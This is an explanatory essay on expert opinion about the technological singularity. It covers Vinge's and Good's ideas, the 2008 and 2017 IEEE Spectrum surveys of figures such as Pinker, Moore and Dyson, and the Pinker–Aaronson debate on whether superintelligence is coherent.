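# Expert opinions on the technological singularity, from Steven Pinker, Gordon Moore and Esther Dyson to the forecasts of 2026

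## What the singularity means and how experts are asked about it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which smarter-than-human intelligence drives change faster than people can follow or predict. The idea dates from the 1950s, and the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave it its present name in the early 1980s. Engineers, philosophers, neuroscientists and heads of companies have since disagreed about whether and when it will happen. Some expect it within decades, some think it will never happen, and some say it has already begun. They disagree partly because they expect different futures and partly because they use "singularity" to mean different events.

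Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks, though authors differ on what qualifies. Superintelligence is an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers suggested setting the threshold at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems improving themselves or building their successors. If each round makes the next one faster or larger, the result is an intelligence explosion. Moore's law, named after the Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Many early predictions of the singularity relied on it.

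### Four claims under one word

The most modest claim is that machines will reach human-level intelligence. This doesn't imply anything about what happens afterwards, since machines could then improve at the ordinary pace of engineering. Chalmers distinguishes three levels. "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is superintelligence. His argument for a singularity has three premises: AI will arrive, AI will lead to AI+, and AI+ will lead to AI++. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each later one. He excludes cases in which a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops intelligent systems from building better ones. Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhere over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

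A stronger claim is that the machines will then improve themselves at a rising pace. The statistician I. J. Good made the best-known version of this claim in 1965, arguing that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops that could drive the improvement, in which AI writes better AI software, designs better chips, or expands chip production. Forethought expects AI to take over the software work first, where delays are shortest, and chip production last, because factories take so long to build.

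"A rising pace" can mean very different things. Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) discusses the equation X′ = gX^φ, where X is the stock of knowledge, X′ is the speed at which it grows, g is a constant, and the exponent φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ is 1, X grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year, and never reaches infinity. If φ is above 1, the percentage itself keeps rising, and X reaches infinity at a finite date. For example, if X starts at 1 and g is 0.02 a year, X reaches about 2.7 after fifty years when φ is 1, but becomes infinite in year fifty when φ is 2. Few people, if any, think real progress could become infinite. Sandberg thinks such an equation can fit growth for a while and then stop applying, so that the infinite point in the model marks a change of regime in the world.

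Exponential growth is often too slow for what people mean by an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that intelligence growing at 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. Most people who write about an intelligence explosion have something faster in mind. Their claim also requires the fast growth to last through many doublings, which is harder to establish than a fast start.

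Another claim is that nobody can know in advance what the world will be like after the singularity, which is where the name comes from. In physics, a singularity lies at the center of a black hole, and an article from the Long Now Foundation quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking as saying that the laws of science and the ability to predict fail there. Vinge told Wired in a 1995 interview, now in Elon University's collection of predictions, that he chose the word because things beyond that point are completely unknowable.

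The remaining claim is that people will merge with machines, through brain implants or by copying their minds into computers. Of the four claims, it is the least closely tied to the singularity, since machines could rapidly become far more intelligent while people stayed as they are. Yet popular accounts often put it at the center. Horgan, a science journalist, wrote in *The Singularity* (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008), a special report of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, that most versions of the singularity involve "bionic brain boosting". Nanowerk's announcement of the issue, *The singularity* (2008), placed superintelligent machines, the transfer of minds into computers and machine consciousness on a single spectrum. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, another contributor, thought the merger made a machine takeover less likely, because he expected people to build the new technology into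 their own heads and bodies and so stay a step ahead of the machines.

An expert can expect human-level machines but reject the idea of runaway growth. Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm Computing and later Numenta, a company that models computer memory on the human neocortex, took this position in IEEE Spectrum's special report, in a feature of short answers from well-known technologists and scientists. He said people will build machines more intelligent than humans, perhaps quickly, but there will be "no runaway growth in intelligence", because exponential growth uses up resources and resources are limited. A simple count of believers and skeptics would put Hawkins among the skeptics, alongside people who doubt that a machine will ever match a human, even though he expects machines to surpass humans.

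### From von Neumann to Vinge

Many authors trace the term "singularity" to *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the mathematician written by a friend the year after his death. In a passage on von Neumann's worry that humanity might one day lose interest in science, Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not go on as people know them. The evidence for this origin is thin, since it is a single second-hand sentence that doesn't date the conversation or mention intelligent machines.

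Vinge added intelligent machines to the idea of the singularity. He first used the term on a conference panel on artificial intelligence in 1982. He used it again in a short opinion piece in the magazine Omni in January 1983, the earliest printed use in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. He wrote there that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Writing as a working author, he also complained that a believable story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough for the world to remain intelligible.

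The essay that spread the idea came ten years later. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a symposium that a NASA research center sponsored, predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. Vinge named four routes:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
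- large computer networks that, together with their users, wake up as one superhuman entity;
- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Only one of these is an AI project in the usual sense. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably much easier than building a mind from nothing, because the hardest development problems are already solved in people. He expected the same sequence to follow from any of the routes. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection allows, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. Minds that ran such experiments much faster still would differ from people as much as people differ from other animals, and they would create more intelligent minds on a shorter time scale.

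In Vinge's reading, von Neumann was still thinking of normal progress, whereas Vinge considered the creation of superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, there would be a glut of technical riches but no singularity.

Vinge based his dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which three of the four routes depend on. The writer Charles Platt had remarked that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years. To avoid doing the same, Vinge named specific years, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. That was more precise than most predictions of its time, but "surprised" is not a probability, so nobody can say how wrong he would be if the event came in 2035.

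Vinge also described how the singularity might never come. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants estimated that hardware as powerful as the brain was ten to forty years away. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the machines of the day might fall short by a factor of as much as ten billion. If the minority was right, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work. Machines would be very powerful, but none would ever become aware.

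Vinge did not change his predicted dates. In IEEE Spectrum in 2008, he stood by 2030, assuming that no catastrophe intervened. *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), his notes for a conference talk, reports that friends kept asking whether the world was on schedule, and that he answered that it still was. Asked whether anyone had learned more about life after the singularity, he answered no. He died in March 2024, more than six years before the end of the period he had predicted.

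### Definitions that conflict

By the 2000s other writers were using the word for other ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the theory and risks of advanced AI, sorted these ideas into three schools in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. He gave each school a core claim and a bolder "strong" claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
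| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict with fair precision when new technologies will arrive | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past | Nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
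| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still, which closes a feedback loop | The loop runs away, like a nuclear chain reaction, and produces superintelligence before it meets physical limits | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky himself |

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to contradict one another. Yudkowsky's example is a forecast for 2099 that extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts both the event horizon view, under which no such forecast is possible, and the intelligence explosion view, under which progress after that date would be far faster than the old curve. Kurzweil, the inventor who expects human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, is the usual target of this complaint.

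The chess example does not support the strong form of the event horizon, in which the future is "absolutely unpredictable." According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay, a person would have to play at Deep Blue's level to know where the chess computer would move. That is true of individual moves, but even a weak player facing Deep Blue can predict the result of the game quite well. Similarly, people who cannot predict each step a superior mind will take can still have some knowledge of the outcome, at least if they know its aims.

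Later authors classified the meanings of "singularity" differently. Sandberg counted nine in the literature, including one in which progress stops accelerating and begins to slow, almost the reverse of what most people have in mind. He agreed that three groupings dominate, and his are close to Yudkowsky's. He added that the change might happen to one small group or to the whole economy, and over anything from computer time to historical time. Chalmers separated a loose sense (ever faster change with unpredictable consequences), a core sense (Good's intelligence explosion) and a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. The strict sense comes from a calculation that assumes computers are designed by other computers, so each doubling of speed halves the time to the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and an infinite number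 fit into four years. Chalmers notes that physics rules this out, but he thinks the process could still carry machines far beyond human capacity in a relatively short time.

### Three ways of asking

Because the singularity has so many meanings, the way someone collects opinions about it matters a good deal. In a luminary survey, an editor chooses well-known people and prints what they say. Readers get the experts' arguments in their own words, but they can't tell how common each view is. Respondents also tend to choose their own definitions. Hawkins, for example, began his answer with "If you define the singularity as" and then rejected the idea he had defined.

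In a survey of researchers, the organizers put the same questions to a defined group, such as everyone who published at certain conferences. The answers form a spread of dates and probabilities with a median. The organizers can ask separately about human-level machines and an intelligence explosion, so a respondent with Hawkins's views could say yes to the first and no to the second.

In a forecasting tournament, people assign probabilities to events that will clearly have happened or not by a set date, and the organizers score the forecasts to record whose probabilities came closest to the truth. The method therefore requires questions with a deadline, such as whether an AI system will pass a particular test by the end of next year. The claim that "the future will be unknowable" can't be scored because there is no date on which anyone could judge it right or wrong.

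## The IEEE Spectrum survey of 2008

*Tech Luminaries Address Singularity*, the survey in which Hawkins gave his answer, appeared in IEEE Spectrum's special report in June 2008. Each of the ten participants had an entry with the same four fields: when the singularity will occur, when machine consciousness will occur, how long Moore's law will continue, and a few sentences of "thoughts". The form thus separated consciousness from the singularity but had no separate field for human-level or superhuman machines. Anyone who expected such machines without runaway growth had to explain that under "thoughts".

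The magazine chose the ten respondents. In *Waiting for the Rapture*, his introduction to the issue, Glenn Zorpette wrote that IEEE Spectrum's editors invited the essayists for their achievements and writings, and that most of them had not publicly embraced or rejected the singularity. He did not explain how the editors picked the respondents. Zorpette himself rejected Kurzweil's conclusion that some people then alive would live indefinitely, writing that "we all know it's wrong". He objected mainly to the promise of immortality, and considered machine consciousness only a matter of time. Nothing shows that his opinion affected the choice of respondents, but readers cannot rule it out.

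Most of the ten were known for their work in the computer industry. The table shortens their answers from Zorpette and Horgan and includes anything each said about timing.

| Respondent | Field | Answer | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas Hofstadter | Computer models of thought, Indiana University | Possible someday, but life and intelligence are more complex than believers think | Probably not in the next couple of centuries |
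| Jeff Hawkins | Founder of Palm Computing and Numenta | Machines will surpass people, without runaway growth | Never |
| John Casti | Computer simulation of complex human systems | The idea is scientifically and philosophically sound | Within 70 years |
| T.J. Rodgers | Founder and head of Cypress Semiconductor | Doesn't believe in technological singularities | None |
| Eric Hahn | Software entrepreneur and investor, formerly at Netscape | Machine intelligence is exciting, but health and education matter more | Within 70 years |
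| Gordon Bell | Computer designer, Microsoft Research | Basically supports the idea, but can't see the steps | Not within 70 years |
| Steven Pinker | Psychology, Harvard | No reason at all to believe in it | Not within 70 years |
| Gordon Moore | Co-founder of Intel | Skeptical, partly because people are more than intellect | Not "for a long time", if ever |
| Jim Fruchterman | Founder of the Benetech Initiative, a social enterprise | Plausible, as a major shift in the rate of technological change | Within 70 years |
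| Esther Dyson | Technology commentator and investor | The singularity of interest will come from biology | Not within 70 years |

The 70-year figure comes second-hand from a blogger, who wrote in a May 2008 summary of Zorpette and Horgan's special report that only Casti, Hahn and Fruchterman expected the singularity within 70 years. The remark doesn't show whether Bell, Pinker and Dyson each expected it later, thought it would never happen, or gave no date.

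### Counting the answers

Taken at face value, the survey has three yes answers (Casti, Hahn and Fruchterman), four no answers (Hawkins, Rodgers, Pinker and Moore) and three qualified ones (Hofstadter, Bell and Dyson). Moore's answer could also count as qualified, because "at least for a long time" doesn't rule out a later singularity. Hahn counts as a yes only because he gave a date, and his comments never say whether he expects a singularity.

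The count depends heavily on the definition. If the singularity only means machines more intelligent than people, at any date, Hawkins moves from no to yes. Bell also counts as a yes, since he defines the singularity as the point when computing can hold all human knowledge and exceed it in solving problems. Casti and Hahn bring the total to four, and Hofstadter thinks it could happen.

If the singularity means an intelligence explosion, it is hard to find a respondent who clearly expects one. Only Hawkins describes machines designing better machines, and he rejects the idea. Bell mentions an exponential that might "take over", but he has trouble picturing this. Casti and Hahn may well have had a feedback loop in mind, but neither mentions one.

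If fast technological progress qualifies as a singularity, even Rodgers comes close to predicting one. He predicted that people would become freer, better educated and smarter, "exponentially so, not as a result of some singularity". Fruchterman, who counts as a believer, predicted only a major shift in the rate of technological change. The two men may expect rather similar futures, and they differ mainly over whether to call the result a singularity.

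Zorpette and Horgan's special report also included a "Who's Who" by Paul Wallich, a scorecard of "true believers, atheists, and agnostics". Those labels would not fit the ten luminaries well, because the count depends so much on the definition.

### Casti, Bell, Fruchterman and Hahn

Casti was the most confident that the singularity would happen, but he gave almost no argument for this view. He thought the only real question was the time frame over which it would unfold. He expected it to end the supremacy of Homo sapiens. A new species would appear, and humans and machines would "go their separate ways". Brooks predicted nearly the opposite in the same issue, that humans and machines would merge.

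Bell had led or contributed to the design of many computers at Digital Equipment Corporation, and his doubt sounds like a designer's. He had trouble seeing "the specific transitions or break points" that would let the exponential carry on from one stage to the next. Long exponential trends in technology are often chains of shorter ones. A single technology improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off near its limits, and the trend continues only if a successor is ready. Believers who extend the overall curve assume that a successor will always turn up. Bell's inability to name the next ones is a reason for uncertainty, but a weaker reason for saying no, since engineers in earlier decades could not have named all of theirs either.

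Fruchterman, a pioneer of software that reads printed text, answered yes but warned that futurists are much better at projecting simple measures of progress, such as Moore's law, than changes in human society and experience. If he is right, a forecaster could correctly predict the speed of computers in 2040 and still have little idea what people will do with them. His answer therefore supports the idea of faster change, but not detailed predictions of life afterwards.

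Hahn mostly wrote about priorities. He called machine intelligence one of the most exciting great problems left in computer science, but thought it mattered much less than what people could do in the next few decades for the health and education of humans already on the planet. That position is compatible with any view about when the singularity will come.

### Rodgers and the missing aliens

Rodgers compared the singularity to extraterrestrial life, saying, "if it were there, we would have seen it by now." Such an argument can be good, depending on how likely people were to have seen the thing if it were real.

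An argument like Rodgers's would have ruled out the airplane in 1900. Suppose someone initially gives the singularity a 50 percent chance. If the theory implied a 90 percent chance that it would have happened by 2008, its failure to appear should lower that estimate to about 9 percent. If the theory implied only a 1 percent chance, the estimate should fall to 49.7 percent. The second case is much closer to the truth, because Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised to see the event before 2005.

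The comparison works better if the singularity could already have happened somewhere else. In IEEE Spectrum's 2017 survey, *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber predicted that intelligent machines would build self-replicating factories in space and transform the whole galaxy within a few million years. The galaxy is more than ten billion years old. If an older civilization had built such machines, there should be signs of them, and astronomers have found none. This is evidence against a singularity, but it has at least two explanations. Civilizations may never produce such machines, or there may be no other civilizations. Rodgers seems to accept the second explanation, but then nobody else could have had a singularity, so the lack of signs isn't evidence against one.

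Rodgers can be read more charitably, though he did not spell out this argument. He ran a chip company, and chip designers had used computers to design the next generation of chips for decades. If that loop could run away by itself, there might have been some sign of it by 2008. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks partial automation is enough to cause a runaway, but a much weaker one against the idea that machines could cause one by doing all the design work without people.

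### The essays by Horgan and Nordmann

The special report also printed longer essays, several of them critical. Horgan had written a book, *The Undiscovered Mind*, about how the mind resists explanation. According to IEEE Spectrum's summary of his essay, believers in an early singularity underestimate the intricacy of the brain. Zorpette added that Horgan and the issue's other writers on the brain agreed that science knows almost nothing about how the brain creates consciousness. This is a serious problem for anyone who plans to copy a mind into a computer, but less so for the claim that machines will become more intelligent than people, because engineers might build such machines without copying the brain or understanding consciousness.

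The philosopher Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, disputed the claim that technological progress is accelerating. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, airplanes, nuclear power, computers, most vaccines and all antibiotics. Child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80 percent over those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen less progress than she had, mainly the information age and the birth-control pill. Believers in the singularity often point to a chart of productivity that is nearly flat until about 1750 and then rises sharply. He attributed the rise to capitalism, which creates new markets and divides labor ever more finely, and did not count this as technological progress.

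One reader, expecting to agree with Nordmann, tested this by listing changes since about 1957. The list grew to dozens of items, from heart pacemakers to cellphones, and the reader ended up disagreeing with him. Neither list is strong evidence, since each depends on what its author included and how much weight each invention gets. The reader's better objection was that past acceleration would support the case for a singularity but isn't necessary for one. Good's argument requires only a machine that is better than people at designing machines, which could arrive even after a century of slow progress. Nordmann's history therefore counts mostly against forecasts like Kurzweil's.

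His argument about extrapolation is stronger. He wrote that Moore's law held up so well partly because the chip industry adopted it as a plan and spent vast sums to meet it. Other technologies have no such plan. His example is the brain-machine interface, which reads signals from the brain and passes them to a computer. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute, and by 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that by 2020 the link would be as fast as speech.

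Almost any curve fits two data points, so the data don't show which one to use. By 2020, the speed would have reached about 173 bits a minute, or some 22 letters, if it had kept rising by the same amount each year, and about 1.4 million bits a minute if it had kept multiplying by twenty every four years. Nordmann thought that both the data and the curve left out the real limit, which was the intense concentration users needed to send each bit. To remove that limit, scientists would have to know far more about how particular thoughts correspond to physical processes in the brain.

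Vinge replied to Zorpette and Horgan in the same issue. He agreed that using trends for outright forecasts was "asking for embarrassment". He still thought that the tendency of life toward greater complexity and the exponential improvement of computer hardware at least raised the possibility of a singularity. He expected demand for better hardware to continue as long as programmers found ways to use it.

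Nordmann also asked why so many intelligent people believed the singularity story. He argued that experts are strict about extraordinary claims in their own field, but in large projects that span several fields they have to take one another's statements on trust. Any survey of luminaries has this problem, for skeptics and believers equally. Moore and Rodgers had to judge claims about minds although their expertise was in chips, and Pinker, an expert on the mind, had to judge the future of technology.

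### Similar collections from 1998 and 2017

Ten years before the IEEE Spectrum survey, the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's idea from science-fiction writers, philosophers and others interested in the far future. They disagreed, even though they wrote at greater length than the luminaries of 2008 and all responded to the same author's idea.

The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford argued that a small resistance is enough to keep any singularity from happening, because nothing works perfectly. The growth equation that Sandberg discusses illustrates his point. In the earlier example, knowledge, X, becomes infinite in year fifty. If we subtract a drag term, 0.0002 times the cube of X, from its speed of growth, knowledge still shoots up soon after year fifty, but then it levels off at 100. Benford is right that friction removes the infinity, but people who lived through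 a hundredfold rise, most of it within a few years, might still call it a singularity.

The novelist David Brin thought a singularity very likely, largely because he found the alternative too awful to accept. He argued that weapons of mass destruction were spreading to ever smaller groups, so humanity needed to grow wiser quickly to survive. This is a reason to hope for a singularity, but it doesn't make one more likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three claims that Vinge had combined: that progress will become extremely fast, that superintelligence will arrive, and that nobody can predict what follows. Bostrom doubted the third because people who build a superintelligence may be able to influence its values and therefore predict some of what it will do.

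In June 2017, IEEE Spectrum surveyed another group of well-known people. It asked when computers would be as capable as the brain, how they would change the world, and whether the respondents had any qualms, but it did not ask about the singularity. The predicted dates ranged from 2029 to many hundreds of years away. Lucien Crowder, who reviewed the answers for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, was struck by how mixed the group was and described the answers as "all over the lot" (Crowder 2017).

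| Respondent | Event the respondent dated | Date given in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | Computers match people in the areas where people still lead | By 2029 |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | Cheap devices have the raw computing power of a human brain | "Soon" |
| Gary Marcus, psychologist | Machines read, understand and reason about new situations as fluently as people | 20 to 50 years |
| Nick Bostrom | Human-level AI | Credible within a small number of decades, with great uncertainty |
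| Martine Rothblatt, founder of a transhumanist movement | Computers as capable as the brain | This century |
| Robin Hanson | Computers as capable as the brain | About a century if people can copy brains into software, two to four centuries if not |
| Rodney Brooks | Machines recognizably as intelligent and as conscious as people | Well over 100 years, maybe many hundred |

This spread comes partly from real disagreement, since Kurzweil and Brooks expected different things of the next few decades, and partly from how respondents interpreted the question. Schmidhuber dated a level of hardware, which doesn't establish when anyone will write the software, while Brooks reworded the question to include consciousness, so averaging their dates would make little sense.

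A forecast could also be both late and dramatic. Hanson thought brainlike computers were probably a century or more away, but that once factories could produce them quickly, the economy might double every month. That would be a singularity by most definitions, and a larger one than Fruchterman's.

Brooks also wrote for the 2008 issue, which makes him useful for comparison. In Zorpette and Horgan, he strongly suspected that machines with humanlike cognition and consciousness would not arrive before 2030. He listed four abilities that such a machine would need: the object recognition of a 2-year-old, the language of a 4-year-old, the dexterity of a 6-year-old and the social understanding of an 8-year-old. Achieving all four, he wrote, might take 10 years or 100. His 2017 answer, a date after 2117, doesn't contradict this, but few readers of the 2008 essay would have guessed a date that late.

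## Steven Pinker and Douglas Hofstadter on minds and machines

Pinker and Hofstadter were the two academics in the 2008 survey who studied the mind. Pinker studied how children acquire language and wrote best sellers about the way the brain works. Hofstadter wrote programs that imitate human thinking, and his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* won a Pulitzer Prize. Both doubted the singularity, but Pinker saw no reason to expect it, while Hofstadter thought it possible but very far off. Hofstadter has since abandoned his timetable, and Pinker has admitted some wrong guesses but kept his main argument.

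### Pinker's case in 2008

In brief comments to Zorpette and Horgan, Pinker made three arguments. First, being able to picture a future doesn't make it likely, or even possible. Second, earlier futurists promised domed cities, underwater cities, jet-pack commuting, mile-high buildings and nuclear-powered cars, and none of them arrived. Third, sheer processing power is not a "pixie dust" that solves every problem.

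The point about imagination is correct, but it only answers people who have no other argument. Vinge had pointed to decades of improving hardware, and Good to machines that design better machines. Either argument may fail, but the point about imagination doesn't refute them. Intelligent machines, unlike domed cities, also have a working example in nature. Brains are physical objects, and if thinking is a kind of computation, as Pinker has long held, a computer could in principle do it. Whether a machine could go far beyond a brain is a separate question, and what people can or can't visualize isn't evidence either way.

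Pinker picked his five failed predictions because they had failed, so they can't be used to judge how often predictions fail. If the futurists of his childhood made a hundred forecasts, the other ninety-five could have come true. In messages that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published in July 2022, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker himself named controlled fission and the moon landings among the cases where it would have been foolish to say "never".

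The five failures also resemble one another more than they resemble AI. They are large or dangerous physical things that would have cost a great deal and given people little they wanted. Pinker's later example, the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner predicted in the 1960s, failed in the same way: he wrote that it would be formidably difficult to build and of dubious benefit. AI may be just as difficult to build, but hardly anyone doubts that a machine able to do skilled work would be worth a lot of money.

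Pinker used a better example, driving, in the same messages. The goal is simple, the driver controls only a few things, and companies had invested heavily in the problem. He would have expected AI to overtake human drivers years before 2022, but at that point he thought it was still years if not decades away. Aaronson replied that the best prototypes, such as Waymo's, already seemed close to human safety in a city with detailed maps. Waymo has since opened driverless taxi services in several American cities. Engineers can clearly take much longer to solve a problem than its apparent difficulty suggests, which is a good reason to predict a later date for the singularity but not to rule it out.

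Pinker's remark about pixie dust was a fair warning in 2008 to anyone who treated a chart of chip speeds as a forecast of AI, because a faster computer doesn't fix a bad program. But he left out the possibility that engineers would find a general learning method that keeps improving as they make it bigger, which they later did. A large language model is a neural network, which is a program with billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers train it to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. In 2020 the AI company OpenAI released GPT-3, which was largely a scaled-up GPT-2.

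By 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus had found that GPT-3 failed at sums such as adding one trophy to two, and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had predicted that larger versions would stop making such mistakes. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) published Pinker's answer, "Perhaps, though I doubt it". Pinker thought that astronomical amounts of text could at best compensate for the lack of a model of the world. GPT-4 later did the sum without trouble. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander reminded him that by the fall of 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

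Pinker's third argument has therefore aged worst. It is still literally true, because processing power was useless without the right kind of network and the text to train it on, but six years of results are evidence against the stronger claim that scale does nothing. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, commenting on the June 2022 exchange, noted that a model ten times larger is usually somewhat better, not ten times better. Training costs grew roughly with the square of the model's size, so a model a hundred times larger would cost about ten thousand times as much to train. Anyone who expects scale to be enough has to explain who will pay for it or how engineers will avoid that growth in cost.

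### Pinker's objection to "superintelligence"

After 2008, Pinker said less about futurists' failed predictions and more about the concept of intelligence. In a 2015 essay for the website Edge, he argued that stories of AI conquest project the psychology of a dominant male onto machines, although solving problems and wanting power are different things. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he added that such stories treat intelligence as an unlimited ability to solve problems. The writer Phil Torres accused him of attacking straw men in a critique excerpted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Critique of existential threats chapter in Enlightenment Now*. On the singularity, Torres had a point, because Good's argument requires only a machine that excels at designing other machines. Such a machine could be ignorant of many things and have no desires of its own.

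Pinker set out his full argument in June 2022, in an exchange that Aaronson hosted on his blog. He separated two questions. The first, whether people think the way GPT-3 does, is a question for cognitive science, and he was confident that they don't. GPT-3 needed half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, whereas children get pretty good at language after three years. The second is whether engineers can reach humanlike AI by enlarging such models. The answer to the first question doesn't settle this one, because a machine can match or beat a natural system while working differently, as airplanes do. This generous concession means that none of the differences between GPT-3 and a child limits what GPT-3's successors can do.

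Pinker argued that "general intelligence" is meaningless because people define it either circularly, as being smarter than humans in every way, or mystically, as a power to solve any problem. He proposed defining intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy that is intelligent for a team trying to win would be stupid for a team trying to lose, and one that works well under professional rules can work poorly under college rules. He wrote that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, because somebody has to build the goal into a system from outside and no physical system can foresee everything. He expected no superintelligence and no singularity, "just better and better gadgets".

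The basketball example doesn't support that conclusion. Andrew Gauthier, a reader of the blog, pointed out that it doesn't distinguish a strategy from the system that comes up with it. A strategy may suit only one set of rules, but the same player can learn both sets, and can also drive a car and look after a child. Generality in this sense is a matter of degree and is measurable. Barak suggested one way to measure it, which is whether a system could work as an above-average employee in 80 percent of professions, starting with remote jobs. This definition is neither circular nor mystical, though the 80 percent threshold is debatable.

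Aaronson admitted that he couldn't define superintelligence, so he offered an example that he thought anyone would recognize. His example was a machine that says whatever Albert Einstein would say, but thinks a thousand times faster. At that speed, a year of thought takes less than nine hours, and a decade less than four days. Starting from the physics of 1904, the machine would find special relativity in hours and general relativity a few days later. He then added a von Neumann, a Jane Austen and a Pinker at the same speed, with thousands of copies of each. If these machines became the leading intellectual force on earth, Aaronson thought, the word "superintelligence" would fit them. He didn't expect anyone to build AI by copying brains, and used the example only to turn a philosophical question into an engineering one.

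One of Pinker's several objections was that in many areas, including quantum physics and world affairs, Einstein was not a genius. In the early 1950s Einstein recommended world government as the only way to prevent humanity's self-destruction, and Pinker would not consider a machine superintelligent for producing such advice in seconds. But a machine could be wrong about politics and quantum physics and still transform the rest of physics. Mateus Araújo, another reader, thought that producing relativity within hours would be quite enough.

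Pinker also argued that speed helps little when a search is exponentially large. If every extra bit in the description of a theory doubles the number of candidates, a thousandfold speed-up equals about ten doublings, so a blind search could cover theories only ten bits longer in the same time. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes a blind search, and Einstein didn't search blindly. Aaronson replied that the imaginary machine had all of Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts before anyone sped it up.

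The computer scientist Ernest Davis made a better version of the objection in the comments. He argued that speeding up a mediocre physicist of 1910 a thousandfold would probably produce thousands of mediocre papers. Davis granted that a sped-up Einstein might have written the great papers of 1905 within a day and general relativity within a week, but he saw no way to be confident about how much more would have followed. Aaronson thought it possible that Einstein would have added little to his work even with a thousand years at his peak, but called this a radical position that needs its own argument.

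Pinker's remaining objection is the most important for the singularity. Science depends on experiments, and work in particle accelerators, laboratories and clinical trials takes time that faster thinking can't eliminate, so speeding up scientists a thousandfold would speed up science by less. In Aaronson's own example, a machine Einstein waits an excruciatingly long time for human physicists to report their results. How much this matters depends on the field. Araújo argued that the theories special relativity built on were in place by 1862, so a fast enough thinker could have discovered it 43 years early without any new experiments. Mathematical problems such as Navier–Stokes need no laboratory, but a new drug still has to be given to patients, and doctors have to wait for the results. Pinker's objection makes an equally sudden jump in every field unlikely, but it allows for very fast progress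 in fields where thinking is the slow part.

The two men debated again in July. The writer Sarah Constantin had noted that Pinker defends *g*, the general factor psychologists derive from the tendency of people who do well on one intelligence test to do well on others. This raised the question of why, if *g* measures something real in people, a machine couldn't have more of it. Pinker answered, in the text Aaronson published, that *g* describes differences among humans and doesn't explain how thinking works. He compared it to a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with better engines often have better sound systems too, but nobody can build a supercar by extrapolating the rating. He added that if a very high test score were enough, superintelligence would have existed since the 1970s, when simple programs could already recall strings of digits far better than any person.

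Pinker then clarified what he meant by "incoherent". He compared "superintelligence" to "superpower" in comic books. Anyone can list Superman's abilities and would recognize him on sight, he argued, but no single advanced physiology produces flight, X-ray vision and cold breath, and steroids won't give a person those powers. Aaronson noticed that this was a new position. In June Pinker had seemed to argue that the word has no meaning, but now he accepted that it has one and denied that such a thing could physically exist. The laws of physics rule out a perpetual motion machine, but Pinker cited no law that rules out superintelligence.

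Aaronson thought it would be a strange coincidence if the human brain had reached the physical limit on intelligence. The width of the birth canal, the need to move around and a tight energy budget all limited its size, and evolution never selected it for algebraic number theory. He also imagined a 19th-century skeptic asking why one machine should let people talk to friends, play music, keep a calendar and do difficult sums. For about a century, the skeptic would have been right to warn engineers that each task was hard, but wrong to argue that no such device could exist.

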